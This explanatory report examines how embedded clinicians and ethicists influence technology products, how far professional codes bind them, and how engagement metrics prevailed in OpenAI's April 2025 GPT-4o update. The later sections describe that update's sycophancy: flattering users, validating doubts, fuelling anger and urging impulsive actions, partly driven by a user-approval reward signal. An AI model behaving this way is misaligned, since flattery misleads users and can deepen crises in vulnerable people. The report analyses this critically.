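# Clinicians and Ethicists in Technology Companies: What They Change and Whether Their Professional Ethics Survive

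## Who are the clinicians and ethicists in technology companies, and what do they do?

Technology companies employ and consult doctors, psychologists, social workers and ethicists to help design products that affect people's health and well-being. These products include AI chatbots, social media, fitness trackers and apps through which patients get medical care. An embedded clinician is a licensed health professional who works inside a company on the design, testing or policy of a product. Ethics staff are employees who assess the ethics of products, whether or not they hold a clinical licence. Clinicians have a professional code (the written duties of their profession), and a licensing board can discipline them or withdraw their right to practise. Their advice can conflict with their employer's targets for growth and use. How much influence it then has depends a good deal on the clinician's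 position in the company.

### Five roles

Job titles differ from company to company, so the roles are easier to tell apart by what each person sees, whom they answer to and what they can stop.

| Role | What they see | Whom they answer to | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater or contractor | Single answers and test cases | The firm that runs the project | Nothing directly; a low grade makes similar answers less likely |
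| Employed clinician on a product or policy team | Plans, test results, some data on users | A manager inside the company | Whatever the company's release process allows |
| Ethics staff | Products that teams bring to them, often late | A manager inside the company | Seldom a launch, unless leaders have made their review compulsory |
| Outside adviser | What the company chooses to show | No one in the company, as a rule | Nothing; they can object or resign |
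| Clinician legally responsible for care | An individual patient | The company, a licensing board and the courts | Their own prescription or treatment |

Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, works as a rater with Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. CNN's Gold reported in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (2026) that Chiao asks a model questions that a patient or a doctor might ask. She then grades the answers against a rubric that she and other experts have agreed, and the developer trains the model towards answers that earn good grades. She also corrects answers that she finds misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor has tens of thousands of such experts, in fields from medicine to wine. On its recruitment page, *Healthcare & Clinical Experts*, Mercor offers clinicians $50 to $180 an hour for project work with no long-term commitment.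 A rater's judgement can reach a very large number of users through training, but the developer decides how much weight to give the grades.

Employed clinicians are fewer and work closer to decisions. At Google, the psychologist Megan Jones Bell is clinical director for consumer and mental health. Her team gives clinical guidance on Fitbit, Pixel and YouTube, according to Stanford Medicine's biographical page *Megan Jones Bell*. A conference biography, eMHIC's *Dr. Megan Jones Bell*, adds model training and policy for Gemini, Google's chatbot. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had hired a full-time psychiatrist with a forensic background to study how its products affect mental health, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Says It's Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist*. The company's event page *AI in Clinical Mental Health* lists Declan Grabb, who has a background in forensic psychiatry, as a researcher on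 its Safety Systems team. All of this information comes from the companies or from biographies, which describe the clinicians' duties but not the results of their work.

Clinical advice sometimes reaches a product through an employee who weighs it against other demands and who may not be a clinician. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, advertised in 2026 for an analyst to turn "expert clinical guidance", internal data and legal or engineering constraints into changes in its mental health safeguards. It also advertised for a *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being*, to write usage policies and advise on safety interventions.

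Many such jobs are in trust and safety, the company function that writes and enforces rules about harmful content and conduct. According to *What We Do*, a page by TSPA, the field's professional association, its members have no set career path or shared disciplinary approach. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety professionals and noted that the work requires no formal training or licence. Of the 27 who mentioned what they had studied, six named social work or psychology. Several interviewees said that colleagues saw them as a cost, or as "blockers" of new products.

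Ethics staff usually have less formal power than their titles suggest. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics workers, but the workers lacked the authority to require changes before a launch and relied on persuasion instead. One of them, Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product".

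Outside advisers are more independent than employees but have less information. Harvard Medical School's *Physicians at the Forefront of Health Care Technology Innovation* distinguishes advisers, who offer a perspective on a company's plans, from chief medical officers, who help run its strategy and oversee regulatory compliance. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of the advisory role in 2025, when it announced a council of outside experts on well-being in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

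The last role, the clinician legally responsible for care, exists mainly in health technology, for instance where doctors prescribe through an app. This clinician has a patient and can refuse to treat or prescribe even when the company would prefer otherwise. Refusing protects that patient but does not by itself change the app.

### Dual loyalty

Dual loyalty is a clinician's conflict between duties to patients or the public and duties to an employer or other third party. In *Dual Loyalty*, Physicians for Human Rights gives the example of an army doctor whose commander wants wounded men back in the fight. The commander may order the doctor to clear them or merely keep mentioning that the enemy outnumbers them. The doctor may feel pressure even if the commander says nothing. Similarly, an employee in a company can soften advice without a manager asking them to.

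The conflict is common in ordinary medicine. *Potential Conflicts of Interest Arising from Dualism of Loyalty Imposed on Employees* (Gramma, Hanganu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,070 staff of hospitals and primary care institutions in Moldova. Of these, 26.1% reported a conflict between the institution's economic interests and the patient's, with managers asking them to save resources at the expense of necessary treatment. Half preferred to discuss such problems only with a colleague, and 40.1% preferred to solve them alone. Moldova's health system is very short of money, so the percentages may not apply to richer countries, and are even less likely to apply to software companies.

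The closest older parallel to the embedded clinician is the company doctor, a physician whom a corporation pays to look after its workers. *The Company Doctor* (Draper, 2003) draws on 100 confidential interviews with company physicians, scientists, and government and labour officials in the United States. One oil company physician told Draper that to succeed in a corporation, "you have to grow new wings, and the old ones atrophy." She found that managers often limited which tests and treatments the doctors could give and what they could tell workers. Managers also read the medical information the doctors had collected when deciding whom to dismiss. Many of the doctors were unhappy about these practices.

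*Case and Commentary* (2000), a teaching case in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, shows how an employer can deny that a company doctor has conflicting duties. A doctor retained by a company concludes that an employee is anxious and depressed and tells the employer. When the man complains, his supervisor replies that he was never the doctor's patient, so the doctor owed him no confidentiality. Under the AMA Code of Medical Ethics, however, company physicians "face a conflict of duties" and, although they have a limited relationship with the people they examine, must still protect their health information. Unlike company doctors, who meet the workers they examine, clinicians embedded in technology companies may never meet a user.

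### From proposal to release

A product change typically passes through seven stages: goal, design, internal testing, A/B test, launch review, release and monitoring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such change in unusual detail for a company account. The change was the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of the models used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

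Teams first set a goal and choose how to measure success. They often measure engagement, or how much people use a product, through figures such as daily active users or time spent. Ali and colleagues repeatedly heard about "North Star" metrics, the main numbers a whole company works to improve. Advisers, employed clinicians and ethics staff can take part at this stage if someone invites them. The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study reported their best experiences when teams consulted them this early, but many teams came to them only after training the model. The aims of the GPT-4o update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

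Designing a chatbot largely means training it. OpenAI first trains a model on good answers written by people or existing models. The model then produces new answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters can write example answers or grade new ones, and employed clinicians can help write the policy that defines a good answer. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

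In its internal testing, OpenAI used automated evaluations to measure skills such as mathematics and conversation, and staff spent time talking to the model. Some safety evaluations were "blocking", or launch gates, which a product must pass before the company may release it. Clinicians and ethics staff can write such tests or judge the answers, but OpenAI's gates dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also tested answers about suicide and health, but no test before release tracked sycophancy, although researchers there were already studying emotional reliance. OpenAI described the people who tried the model by hand as experienced model designers, and its account mentions no clinician among them.

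The next step is the A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a paper from the streaming company Spotify, separates success metrics, which a product change should improve, from guardrail metrics, which it must not make worse. In its example, a team tries to increase the minutes of music people play and checks that podcast minutes do not fall. Both metrics measure engagement. A clinician who wants the test to detect harm has to get a measure of harm added before it starts. OpenAI's test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. The users in it seemed to like the new model.

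At launch review, somebody weighs all this and decides whether to launch. Some companies require sign-off, which is formal approval from a named person, who could be a clinician. The Spotify paper describes the reasoning behind launch decisions as "seldom transparent" and different from team to team. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for A/B tests. A central board sets in advance how much expected loss on a metric the company will accept, and a launch that exceeds the threshold does not go ahead. Noisy experiments exceed the threshold more often, so a team cannot get a change approved by testing it on too few people. The board can also combine losses on several metrics, but it must then decide how much each is worth relative to the others. This rule could protect users' well-being only if well-being were one of the metrics, and the "health metrics" that the paper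 treats as non-negotiable are system delays and server errors.

OpenAI had no such rule for model behaviour. Some of its testers reported that the new model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed these reports against good evaluation and A/B test results, launched the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The release took two days, 24 and 25 April. Staff monitored early use over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full return to the older version on Monday, which took about another 24 hours. Trust and safety staff do much of their work during monitoring, when a clinician on the team can also examine what happens to real users. A clinician who treats patients through the product also sees its effects at this stage, in individual patients. After the episode OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for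 blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative.

### Three levels of influence

An expert can change how a feature responds, whether it ships, or what the company optimises for. Chiao changes how a feature responds when she rewrites an unsafe answer. So does Google's clinical director when the company shortens the route from a Gemini conversation to crisis support. Jones Bell and Laurie Richardson, Google's head of trust and safety, announced that 2026 change in *An update on our mental health work*. Changing whether a feature ships would have meant holding back the GPT-4o update, but the testers' doubts were not enough to stop its release.

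The third level concerns the targets themselves. Dave, a trust and safety worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, was once told that a North Star metric for ethics or fairness, backed by the chief executive, "would have just changed everything". James, an intern at a company that depended on engagement for revenue, had to prove that it would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw such concrete evidence. At an AI company, the weights on the reward signals also determine what the product is optimized for.

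A change at the first level, such as a better answer to a suicidal user, may matter more than a month's delay to a launch. But it is usually easier for the company to accept, because the company can take a good deal of advice about wording and crisis links without giving up any growth. A long list of improved responses is therefore weak evidence that clinicians have any say over launches or targets.

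### The limits of the public record

Most of what outsiders know about these clinicians and ethicists comes from lawsuits, leaks and company statements. Lawsuits and leaks tend to reveal cases in which a manager overruled a warning, since a plaintiff's lawyer has little reason to publish the minutes of a meeting where the manager agreed. A complaint is also one side's version until a court has tested it. Company posts, by contrast, tend to describe advice that the company took. If a psychologist talks a team out of a feature in its first week, there may be no product or document for anyone to find. An employee who decides not to raise a worry may also leave no record.

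Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. One interviewee, a director outside the ethics team, insisted that his company was well managed and that ethical problems "rarely surface" there. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his own part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. The same paper cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that were not implemented, but this figure does not show how many of their other recommendations were adopted.

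The choice of interviewees may also matter. Most of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees wanted above all to protect users, whereas an earlier study with 64 interviews had concluded that trust and safety staff mainly protect their companies. All but two of the 47 still worked in the technology sector, so the study included few, if any, people who had left it in disgust or exhaustion. The interviewees also felt that outsiders noticed failures more than successes. One thought that a team had deserved applause for quickly removing a livestream of a mass shooting but had been criticized instead.

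OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode is a rare example of a company describing how it overrode its testers. OpenAI published it only after withdrawing the update, and did not disclose how many testers had objected or who made the final decision.

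## Do professional codes bind a clinician who has no patients?

Professional codes mostly do bind clinicians who have no patients, but they seldom oblige them to refuse an order. The main American and British codes cover clinicians who use their training outside the consulting room, including inside a company. When an employer's order conflicts with the code, most codes require the clinician to object and look for a solution, but leave open what happens if the employer insists. The codes bind clinicians morally in more situations than licensing boards can punish. A board's power depends on what the law counts as practising the profession and, in most cases, on somebody complaining.

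### What each code requires of an employee

Psychologists in the United States work under the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). The code applies to the scientific, educational or professional work they do "as psychologists", whether or not they have patients. This includes program design, policy development and organizational consulting, both in person and over the internet. A psychologist hired to apply psychology to a company's app therefore falls within the code, though one who has moved into general management could argue that the job is no longer a psychologist's.

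Under Standard 1.03, psychologists whose organization's demands conflict with the code must clarify the nature of the conflict, make known their commitment to the code and "take reasonable steps to resolve the conflict" consistently with it. They may never use the standard to justify violating human rights. Until 2010, when the APA removed the phrase, they had to resolve such conflicts in the code's favour only "to the extent feasible". The standard does not require psychologists to refuse or resign, but it does not give them permission to obey either. A duty to refuse has to come from another standard that prohibits the work itself.

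Standard 3.04, on avoiding harm, is the most likely to apply. It protects clients, patients, students, research participants, organizational clients "and others with whom they work". It is doubtful that a psychologist "works with" the millions of people who use a product. The code's general principles are wider and mention "other affected persons", but they are ideals, and the APA does not allow sanctions based on them. Standard 2.01(e) may reach further. In emerging areas that have no recognized standards of training, it requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to protect a similar list of people, which ends with "others" rather than "others with whom they work". Designing prompts for a chatbot or a social feed could well be such an area.

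Standard 3.11 covers services that a psychologist delivers "to or through organizations". The psychologist must tell clients beforehand, and where appropriate the people directly affected, what the services are for, who the client is, who will see the information and how far it will stay confidential. If the organization forbids this, the psychologist must tell people so at the outset. The rule suits a psychologist who assesses job applicants for an employer, but it is much harder to apply to an app, whose users seldom know that a psychologist worked on it.

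The APA is now rewriting the code. According to the Psychotherapy Bulletin, the last comprehensive revision dates from 2002. The December 2024 draft, the APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), lists artificial intelligence and the development of digital therapeutics among the areas it covers. It adds a duty to minimize the negative impact of psychologists' decisions on "the relevant communities". It also requires psychologists to make reasonable efforts to intervene if they learn that others are using their work for biased and unfair manipulation of groups.

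The draft's rule on employers is nearly the same as the present one, with "attempt to resolve" in place of "take reasonable steps to resolve". Another passage could narrow the duty to avoid harm, because it provides that psychologists' decisions "do not constitute harm" merely because some people suffer negative outcomes. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) published an update from the drafting task force, which had received more than 2,650 comments and expected to issue another draft for comment. The APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for the August 2026 convention, still described the revision as under way. The 2002 text, as amended, remains in force until the revision ends.

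For doctors, the AMA's *Ethics guidance for physicians in nonclinical roles* (2022) is the closest American text. Under it, physicians act within their profession whenever they use medical knowledge and values in roles that affect the well-being of patients, singly or in groups. An earlier version, the AMA's *Ethical Guidelines for Physicians in Administrative or Other Non-clinical Roles* (2013), was blunter: a physician's ethical obligations "are not suspended" in such a position. The current opinion allows competing obligations to temper the duty to patients in the light of three considerations:

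- the role's effect on the health of individuals and communities
- how far people see the physician as representing the medical profession
- how far the physician relies on medical training to do the job.

These considerations help a doctor judge how much of the duty remains, but they do not settle when to refuse. The AMA's opinion on medical directors, physicians who oversee medical decisions for insurers and similar bodies, is firmer. According to the AMA summary, physicians who use their medical knowledge on behalf of third parties "must uphold their core obligation to promote patients' best interests". A neighbouring opinion is even firmer. According to its AMA summary, physicians who supervise practitioners who also employ them must exercise independent judgement, even if this puts them "at odds with the employer". That opinion concerns patient care, however, and a product team has no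 patients. All three opinions appear in the AMA's *Opinions on Inter-Professional Relationships*, a chapter that carries a notice that they are guidance and not rules of law.

Social workers have the clearest instruction. Under the *Code of Ethics* of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW), they should generally keep their commitments to employers, but they should not allow an employer's policies or orders to interfere with their ethical practice. They should also take reasonable steps to make the organization's practices consistent with the code. This comes close to a duty to refuse, since a social worker who carries out an unethical order has allowed it to interfere. Even so, the code's introduction tells social workers facing such a conflict to make a responsible effort to resolve it and, if they cannot, to seek advice before deciding. The code also defines clients broadly,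 including organizations and communities as well as individuals, so a company social worker's client might be the users or the company itself.

In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) writes the guidance for doctors and controls their registration. Under its guidance on leadership and management, doctors remain responsible for patients' safety and well-being when they do non-clinical work, and they answer to the GMC for decisions a non-doctor could have made. Its guidance on raising concerns, which is phrased in terms of patients, includes an escalation procedure that the American codes lack. A doctor who believes that an organization's systems or policies endanger patients must raise the concern, normally with a manager first, then with a regulator if the organization fails to act. If patients remain at risk, the doctor may consider going public, provided this does not breach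 confidentiality. Doctors must not sign contracts that restrict them from raising concerns about patient safety.

### When a licensing board can act

A professional association can expel a member, but only a licensing board can take away the right to practise. The two powers overlap because many boards use the associations' codes. The APA notes that psychology boards may impose sanctions for breaches of its code whether or not the psychologist is a member. California, where many technology companies have their headquarters, requires its psychology board to use the APA code as its standard in disciplinary cases. In Australia, by contrast, the regulator has applied its own code to every psychologist since December 2025, while the professional society's code governs only its members, according to the International Association of Applied Psychology's page *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant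 to Psychology*.

Boards can discipline only people within their jurisdiction. The best-known American ruling on a doctor in a company job is *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners*, which the Arizona Court of Appeals decided in 1997. John Murphy, medical director of the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Arizona, refused to approve a gallbladder operation in advance because he judged it medically unnecessary. The surgeon operated anyway and complained to the state medical board, which sent Murphy a letter of concern, a mild measure. Murphy and the insurer argued that he had made a decision about insurance cover, over which the board had no authority.

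The court sided with the board, in a ruling that binds only Arizona. To decide whether the operation was necessary, Murphy had to judge whether it suited the patient's symptoms and diagnosis and whether it was consistent with good medical practice. Those were medical judgements, whatever his job title, and the board could review them even though he was not practising medicine in the traditional sense.

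In a court that followed *Murphy*, a corporate title alone would not protect a psychologist who designs notifications, because the *Murphy* court looked at the content of the decision. But Murphy himself had made a decision about one named patient who had a diagnosis, and he had overruled the patient's treating surgeon. A notification sent to every teenager on a platform involves no diagnosis or individual treatment. The court's reasoning applies better to a clinician who sets the rule an app uses to decide that a particular user needs urgent help, and better still to one who reviews individual cases.

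Laws on psychology may apply more broadly than laws on medicine. California's definition of practising psychology includes services to organizations or the public that apply psychological principles to "influencing behavior". A literal reading would cover a licensed psychologist who uses research on motivation to bring people back to an app. It would also cover much advertising, which is a reason to expect a court to read the definition narrowly. No board is publicly known to have disciplined a psychologist for designing a product to increase its use.

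In a far graver case, New York's disciplinary office rejected a broad reading of what counts as practicing psychology. In 2010 it declined to investigate John Leso, an army psychologist accused in a complaint of helping to design abusive interrogations at Guantánamo Bay. The office considered the alleged conduct outside the practice of psychology as the state defined it. A court later dismissed a psychologist's challenge to that decision for lack of standing. Under the office's interpretation, a psychologist with no patient can use professional knowledge against a person's interests and remain outside the office's jurisdiction.

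British doctors have less room for this argument. In 1998 the General Medical Council struck off John Roylance, a doctor who was chief executive of a hospital trust in Bristol, for failing to act on warnings about children dying after heart surgery. He had not treated the children, and he argued that he had been acting as a manager. The Privy Council, then the court of appeal for such cases, upheld the decision in 1999. But Roylance ran a hospital, and the people at risk were its patients, so a doctor at a social media company would be a harder case.

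Many psychologists in technology companies are researchers who never held a licence, so no licensing board can discipline them. A company that finds a licensed psychologist's objections inconvenient can give the task to an unlicensed one. Complaints are also unlikely. The complaint in Murphy's case came from a surgeon who knew who had overruled him, but a teenager who stays up late using an app does not know who wrote its messages.

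### Two tests of the will to enforce

After 2001, the APA had to decide whether its code allowed psychologists to assist in military interrogations. In 2005 it set up a task force on psychological ethics and national security. Most of the task force's voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies, and it concluded that psychologists could ethically assist. Critics argued for years that the APA was shielding abuse, and in 2014 the association hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate.

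Hoffman's report, published in July 2015, concluded that APA officials had colluded with Department of Defense officials to keep the ethical guidance loose, so that it limited psychologists no more than the department's own rules did. He thought the APA officials mainly wanted to please the department, a large employer of psychologists. He also criticized the association's handling of ethics complaints, which in his view put protecting psychologists ahead of protecting the public. The report rests on internal emails and interviews, which makes it stronger evidence than an accusation from outside. Several of the people it criticized dispute its findings and have sued for defamation.

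The APA's governing council voted almost unanimously in August 2015 to keep psychologists out of national security interrogations. A year later, as the psychologist Elizabeth Carll reported, the council added a ban on torture to the standard on avoiding harm. Under the new text, psychologists "do not participate in, facilitate, assist, or otherwise engage in torture". This wording leaves psychologists bound by it no room to negotiate with an employer. The association can evidently write a flat prohibition, but it took a decade of controversy and an outside investigation to produce this one.

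A much milder test came in August 2018, when about 50 psychologists signed a letter to the APA. The child psychologist Richard Freed and the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, an advocacy group, helped organize it. The signers objected that colleagues were using psychological research to design games and social media that children found hard to put down, often without the children or their parents knowing. They called for a formal public condemnation of psychologists' part in this work and for efforts to educate parents about its harms.

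As far as the public record shows, the APA did not condemn any members, and no disciplinary case followed. It later advised the public, issuing a health advisory on adolescents' social media use in 2023 and a report in 2024 that criticized features such as endless scrolling and notifications as ill-suited to young people. Both addressed the products and their risks but not the conduct of the psychologists who had worked on them. The APA had reasons for caution, since the evidence that screen time harms children was disputed and a condemnation of "persuasive design" might also have covered apps that help people exercise or stop smoking. But since it now criticizes these features, it could also tell its members whether they may design them.

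The two episodes differ greatly in seriousness, but in both the profession stood to gain from good relations with the organizations that employed its members. Technology companies now have closer ties with the APA than they had in 2018. A banner on the APA's *Editorial Fellow* page names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of the association's Center for Behavioral Science and AI. This does not show that the companies influence the APA's ethics work, but Hoffman's findings give members reason to watch such relationships. According to the APA's *EC Call for Nominations 2027-2029*, the Ethics Committee still judges complaints against members and continues to expand its consultation and education.

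### A request to keep teenagers online

Suppose a social media company asks a licensed psychologist to write the message that appears when a user under 18 tries to log off. The product manager suggests something like "Your friends are still here. Are you sure you want to miss out?" The psychologist knows that many of these users will see the message late at night, and expects that some will lose sleep because of it.

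The work is plainly professional under the APA code, since the company wants the psychologist's knowledge of adolescents. Standard 1.03 requires the psychologist to tell the manager why the request conflicts with the code and to try to resolve the conflict. The psychologist might reasonably propose a neutral message, switching the prompt off after 10 p.m., or measuring sleep in the A/B test. If the manager rejects all of these, the psychologist's next step depends on whether the teenagers count among the "others" whom the standards on harm protect. If they do, and the harm is foreseeable and avoidable, the psychologist should not write the message. If they do not, the psychologist has met the duty by objecting.

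The 2024 draft would slightly strengthen the psychologist's position. Teenagers on one platform could qualify as a relevant community, and a message that uses their fear of exclusion might be unfair manipulation. But the draft's rule against manipulative platforms applies mainly to psychologists who use them in their work. A psychologist who helps build one would have to rely on the duty to intervene when others misuse a psychologist's work.

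If the company asks a psychiatrist instead, the three considerations in the AMA's guidance apply. The message affects young people's health and draws on medical training, and if the company advertises that psychiatrists helped design its app, the public will see the psychiatrist as speaking for medicine. There is therefore little reason to relax the usual duties. But the opinion refers to patients, and most of the teenagers are not anyone's patients. The psychiatrist has strong ethical grounds to decline but cannot cite an explicit rule.

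A social worker could cite the NASW code, which includes a duty to respect clients' self-determination. A prompt that tries to change the mind of someone who has just decided to leave works directly against that duty. If the teenagers are clients, the social worker should put the duty ahead of the manager's instruction. The company might reply that it is the client. That argument would be weak if it had hired the social worker to look after young users, and stronger if it had hired them to run its recruitment.

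A British doctor would have to raise the concern if the message put patients at risk, and could not accept a contract that barred them from doing so. If managers ignored a serious danger, the doctor could take the concern outside the company. If a prompt made some users lose half an hour of sleep, a regulator might well conclude that patients were not at risk. Practitioner psychologists in the UK have a different regulator, the Health and Care Professions Council.

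All four codes would support a written objection that gives a reason and offers an alternative. A clinician who objects, loses the argument and then writes the message is unlikely to be disciplined under any of them. A clinician who wants to refuse can cite professional duty, but the code probably has no sentence that the manager would accept as final. The clinician's legal protection is a separate matter, as is the duty to protect, which arises when a particular person is in danger.

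### Codes written for one patient at a time

The first argument that the codes still bind is their scope. The APA chose to include program design and organizational work, and the AMA chose to include groups of patients. If a code lapsed whenever a clinician took a corporate job, it would also be easy to evade, and it would not apply where one decision can affect the most people. Companies hire clinicians partly because the public trusts the professions, and that trust depends on clinicians keeping their duties when someone else is paying. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research*, by Breault and Knafl (2020), quotes the AMA's principle that doctors must place patients' welfare above their own interests "or obligations to others", which include obligations to an employer.

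Critics of the codes mostly accept that they apply but complain that they give poor guidance. Lowman and Cooper (2025), in *Toward More Complex Ethical Models*, argue that successive versions of the APA code never properly considered the practice of psychology in organizations. They consider most of the references to organizations that the APA added in 2002 to be minor changes of wording, except for Standard 3.11. They write about psychologists who consult to organizations, but their criticism applies more strongly to product work, where the people affected are neither clients nor colleagues.

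Informed consent is difficult to apply to product design. A therapist explains a treatment to one person, who can ask questions and decline, whereas a product team changes a default setting for everyone at once. Every version of the setting, including the old one, influences behaviour. Asking every user to consent to every change would be unworkable, and a line in the terms of service would not be consent in the therapist's sense.

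Harm is even harder to judge. A reminder sent to ten million teenagers might prompt 50,000 of them to answer a lonely friend and keep 20,000 awake for an extra hour (the numbers are invented). A therapist whose advice would make a patient lose sleep could weigh that against the patient's other needs. Here the benefits and harms fall on different people, and avoiding harm to each of them would rule out almost any change to a large product. Public health has ways of reasoning about such trade-offs, such as comparing total benefits with total harms, giving extra weight to vulnerable groups and choosing the least intrusive measure that works. The AMA's reference to the health of communities and the APA draft's duty towards communities move towards this approach, but neither explains how to weigh the benefits and harms.

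These difficulties weaken the codes most in close cases. A company can rely on them much less in the log-off example, where the message exists to override a choice the user has just made and mostly benefits the company, so a clinician can see the problem without a theory of population ethics.

The definition of "reasonable" may matter more in the long run. Most of the relevant duties in the APA code are to take reasonable steps, and the code defines "reasonable" as the prevailing judgement "of psychologists engaged in similar activities in similar circumstances". For a psychologist on a product team, those peers are other psychologists on product teams. A psychologist who writes the log-off message when asked has a defence under the code as long as most of those peers do the same.

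## How does clinical judgement fare against engagement metrics when a product ships?

In the cases on public record, clinical judgement tends to lose to engagement metrics when the people deciding on a launch see it as an opinion and see engagement as a number. The best documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI launched despite its own testers' doubts. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds much that the company's account left out. Some employees spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

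### The version called HH

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial because researchers cared more about whether their demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

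For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They took the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH before the release. A member told the Times that the team thought HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI described the objection more mildly, saying that some testers worried about tone and style but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The difference matters because a warning about a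 known risk deserves more weight than a complaint about style. In both accounts, the company went with the preference of users in the A/B test.

The testers had no sycophancy score to compare with the A/B results. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not finished building a test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so building such a test was feasible.

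Users complained as soon as HH came out. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing HH within days and blamed the flattery on the weight it had given users' approval in training.

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first public explanation, described GG as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore returned to a version that was still sycophantic, though less so.

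The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how common such crises are or whether a particular version of ChatGPT caused any of them.

Neither the Times nor OpenAI reported that any of the objectors was a clinician. The case is still relevant to clinicians because a psychiatrist who found HH's answers too validating would have had the same kind of subjective evidence, a trained reader's impression of some conversations. OpenAI hesitated to hold back the update based on "subjective flags" alone. A clinician might have explained the danger better, for instance by pointing out what constant agreement can do to someone with a delusion, but we can't tell from this case whether managers would have listened.

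The decision has a reasonable defence. The newsletter Interconnects noted that odd models are common in AI development, and that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check before a release. Almost all of them looked good. A company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. A manager deciding how far to trust the testers would want to know how often their earlier doubts had proved right, but OpenAI's account doesn't include that figure.

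The pressure for growth continued after OpenAI made ChatGPT safer. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and that autumn it improved the model further with clinicians' help. Some users found the new model cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

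According to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), making the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer while Google's Gemini was growing. ChatGPT also missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI could also gain users with a faster or more accurate chatbot, so a growth target does not prove that it wanted a more flattering one. The Times did not describe the memo's other goals, so it is unclear whether any concerned users' well-being.

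### The study of emotional use and the break reminder

In May 2024, OpenAI introduced a voice mode so lifelike that outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. The company's safety researchers worked with a team at the MIT Media Lab to measure how such use affected people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which combined an analysis of ordinary use with a randomized trial.

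For the first part, the team surveyed 4,076 users and ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations. The classifiers looked for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Even among about 6,000 of the heaviest users of voice mode, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. The researchers warned that harm concentrated in so few people might not show up in a platform-wide average.

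*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the trial, which recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialized less, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and used it more compulsively.

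Voice was less of a problem than the researchers had feared. For the same amount of time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. These advantages shrank or disappeared with heavy use.

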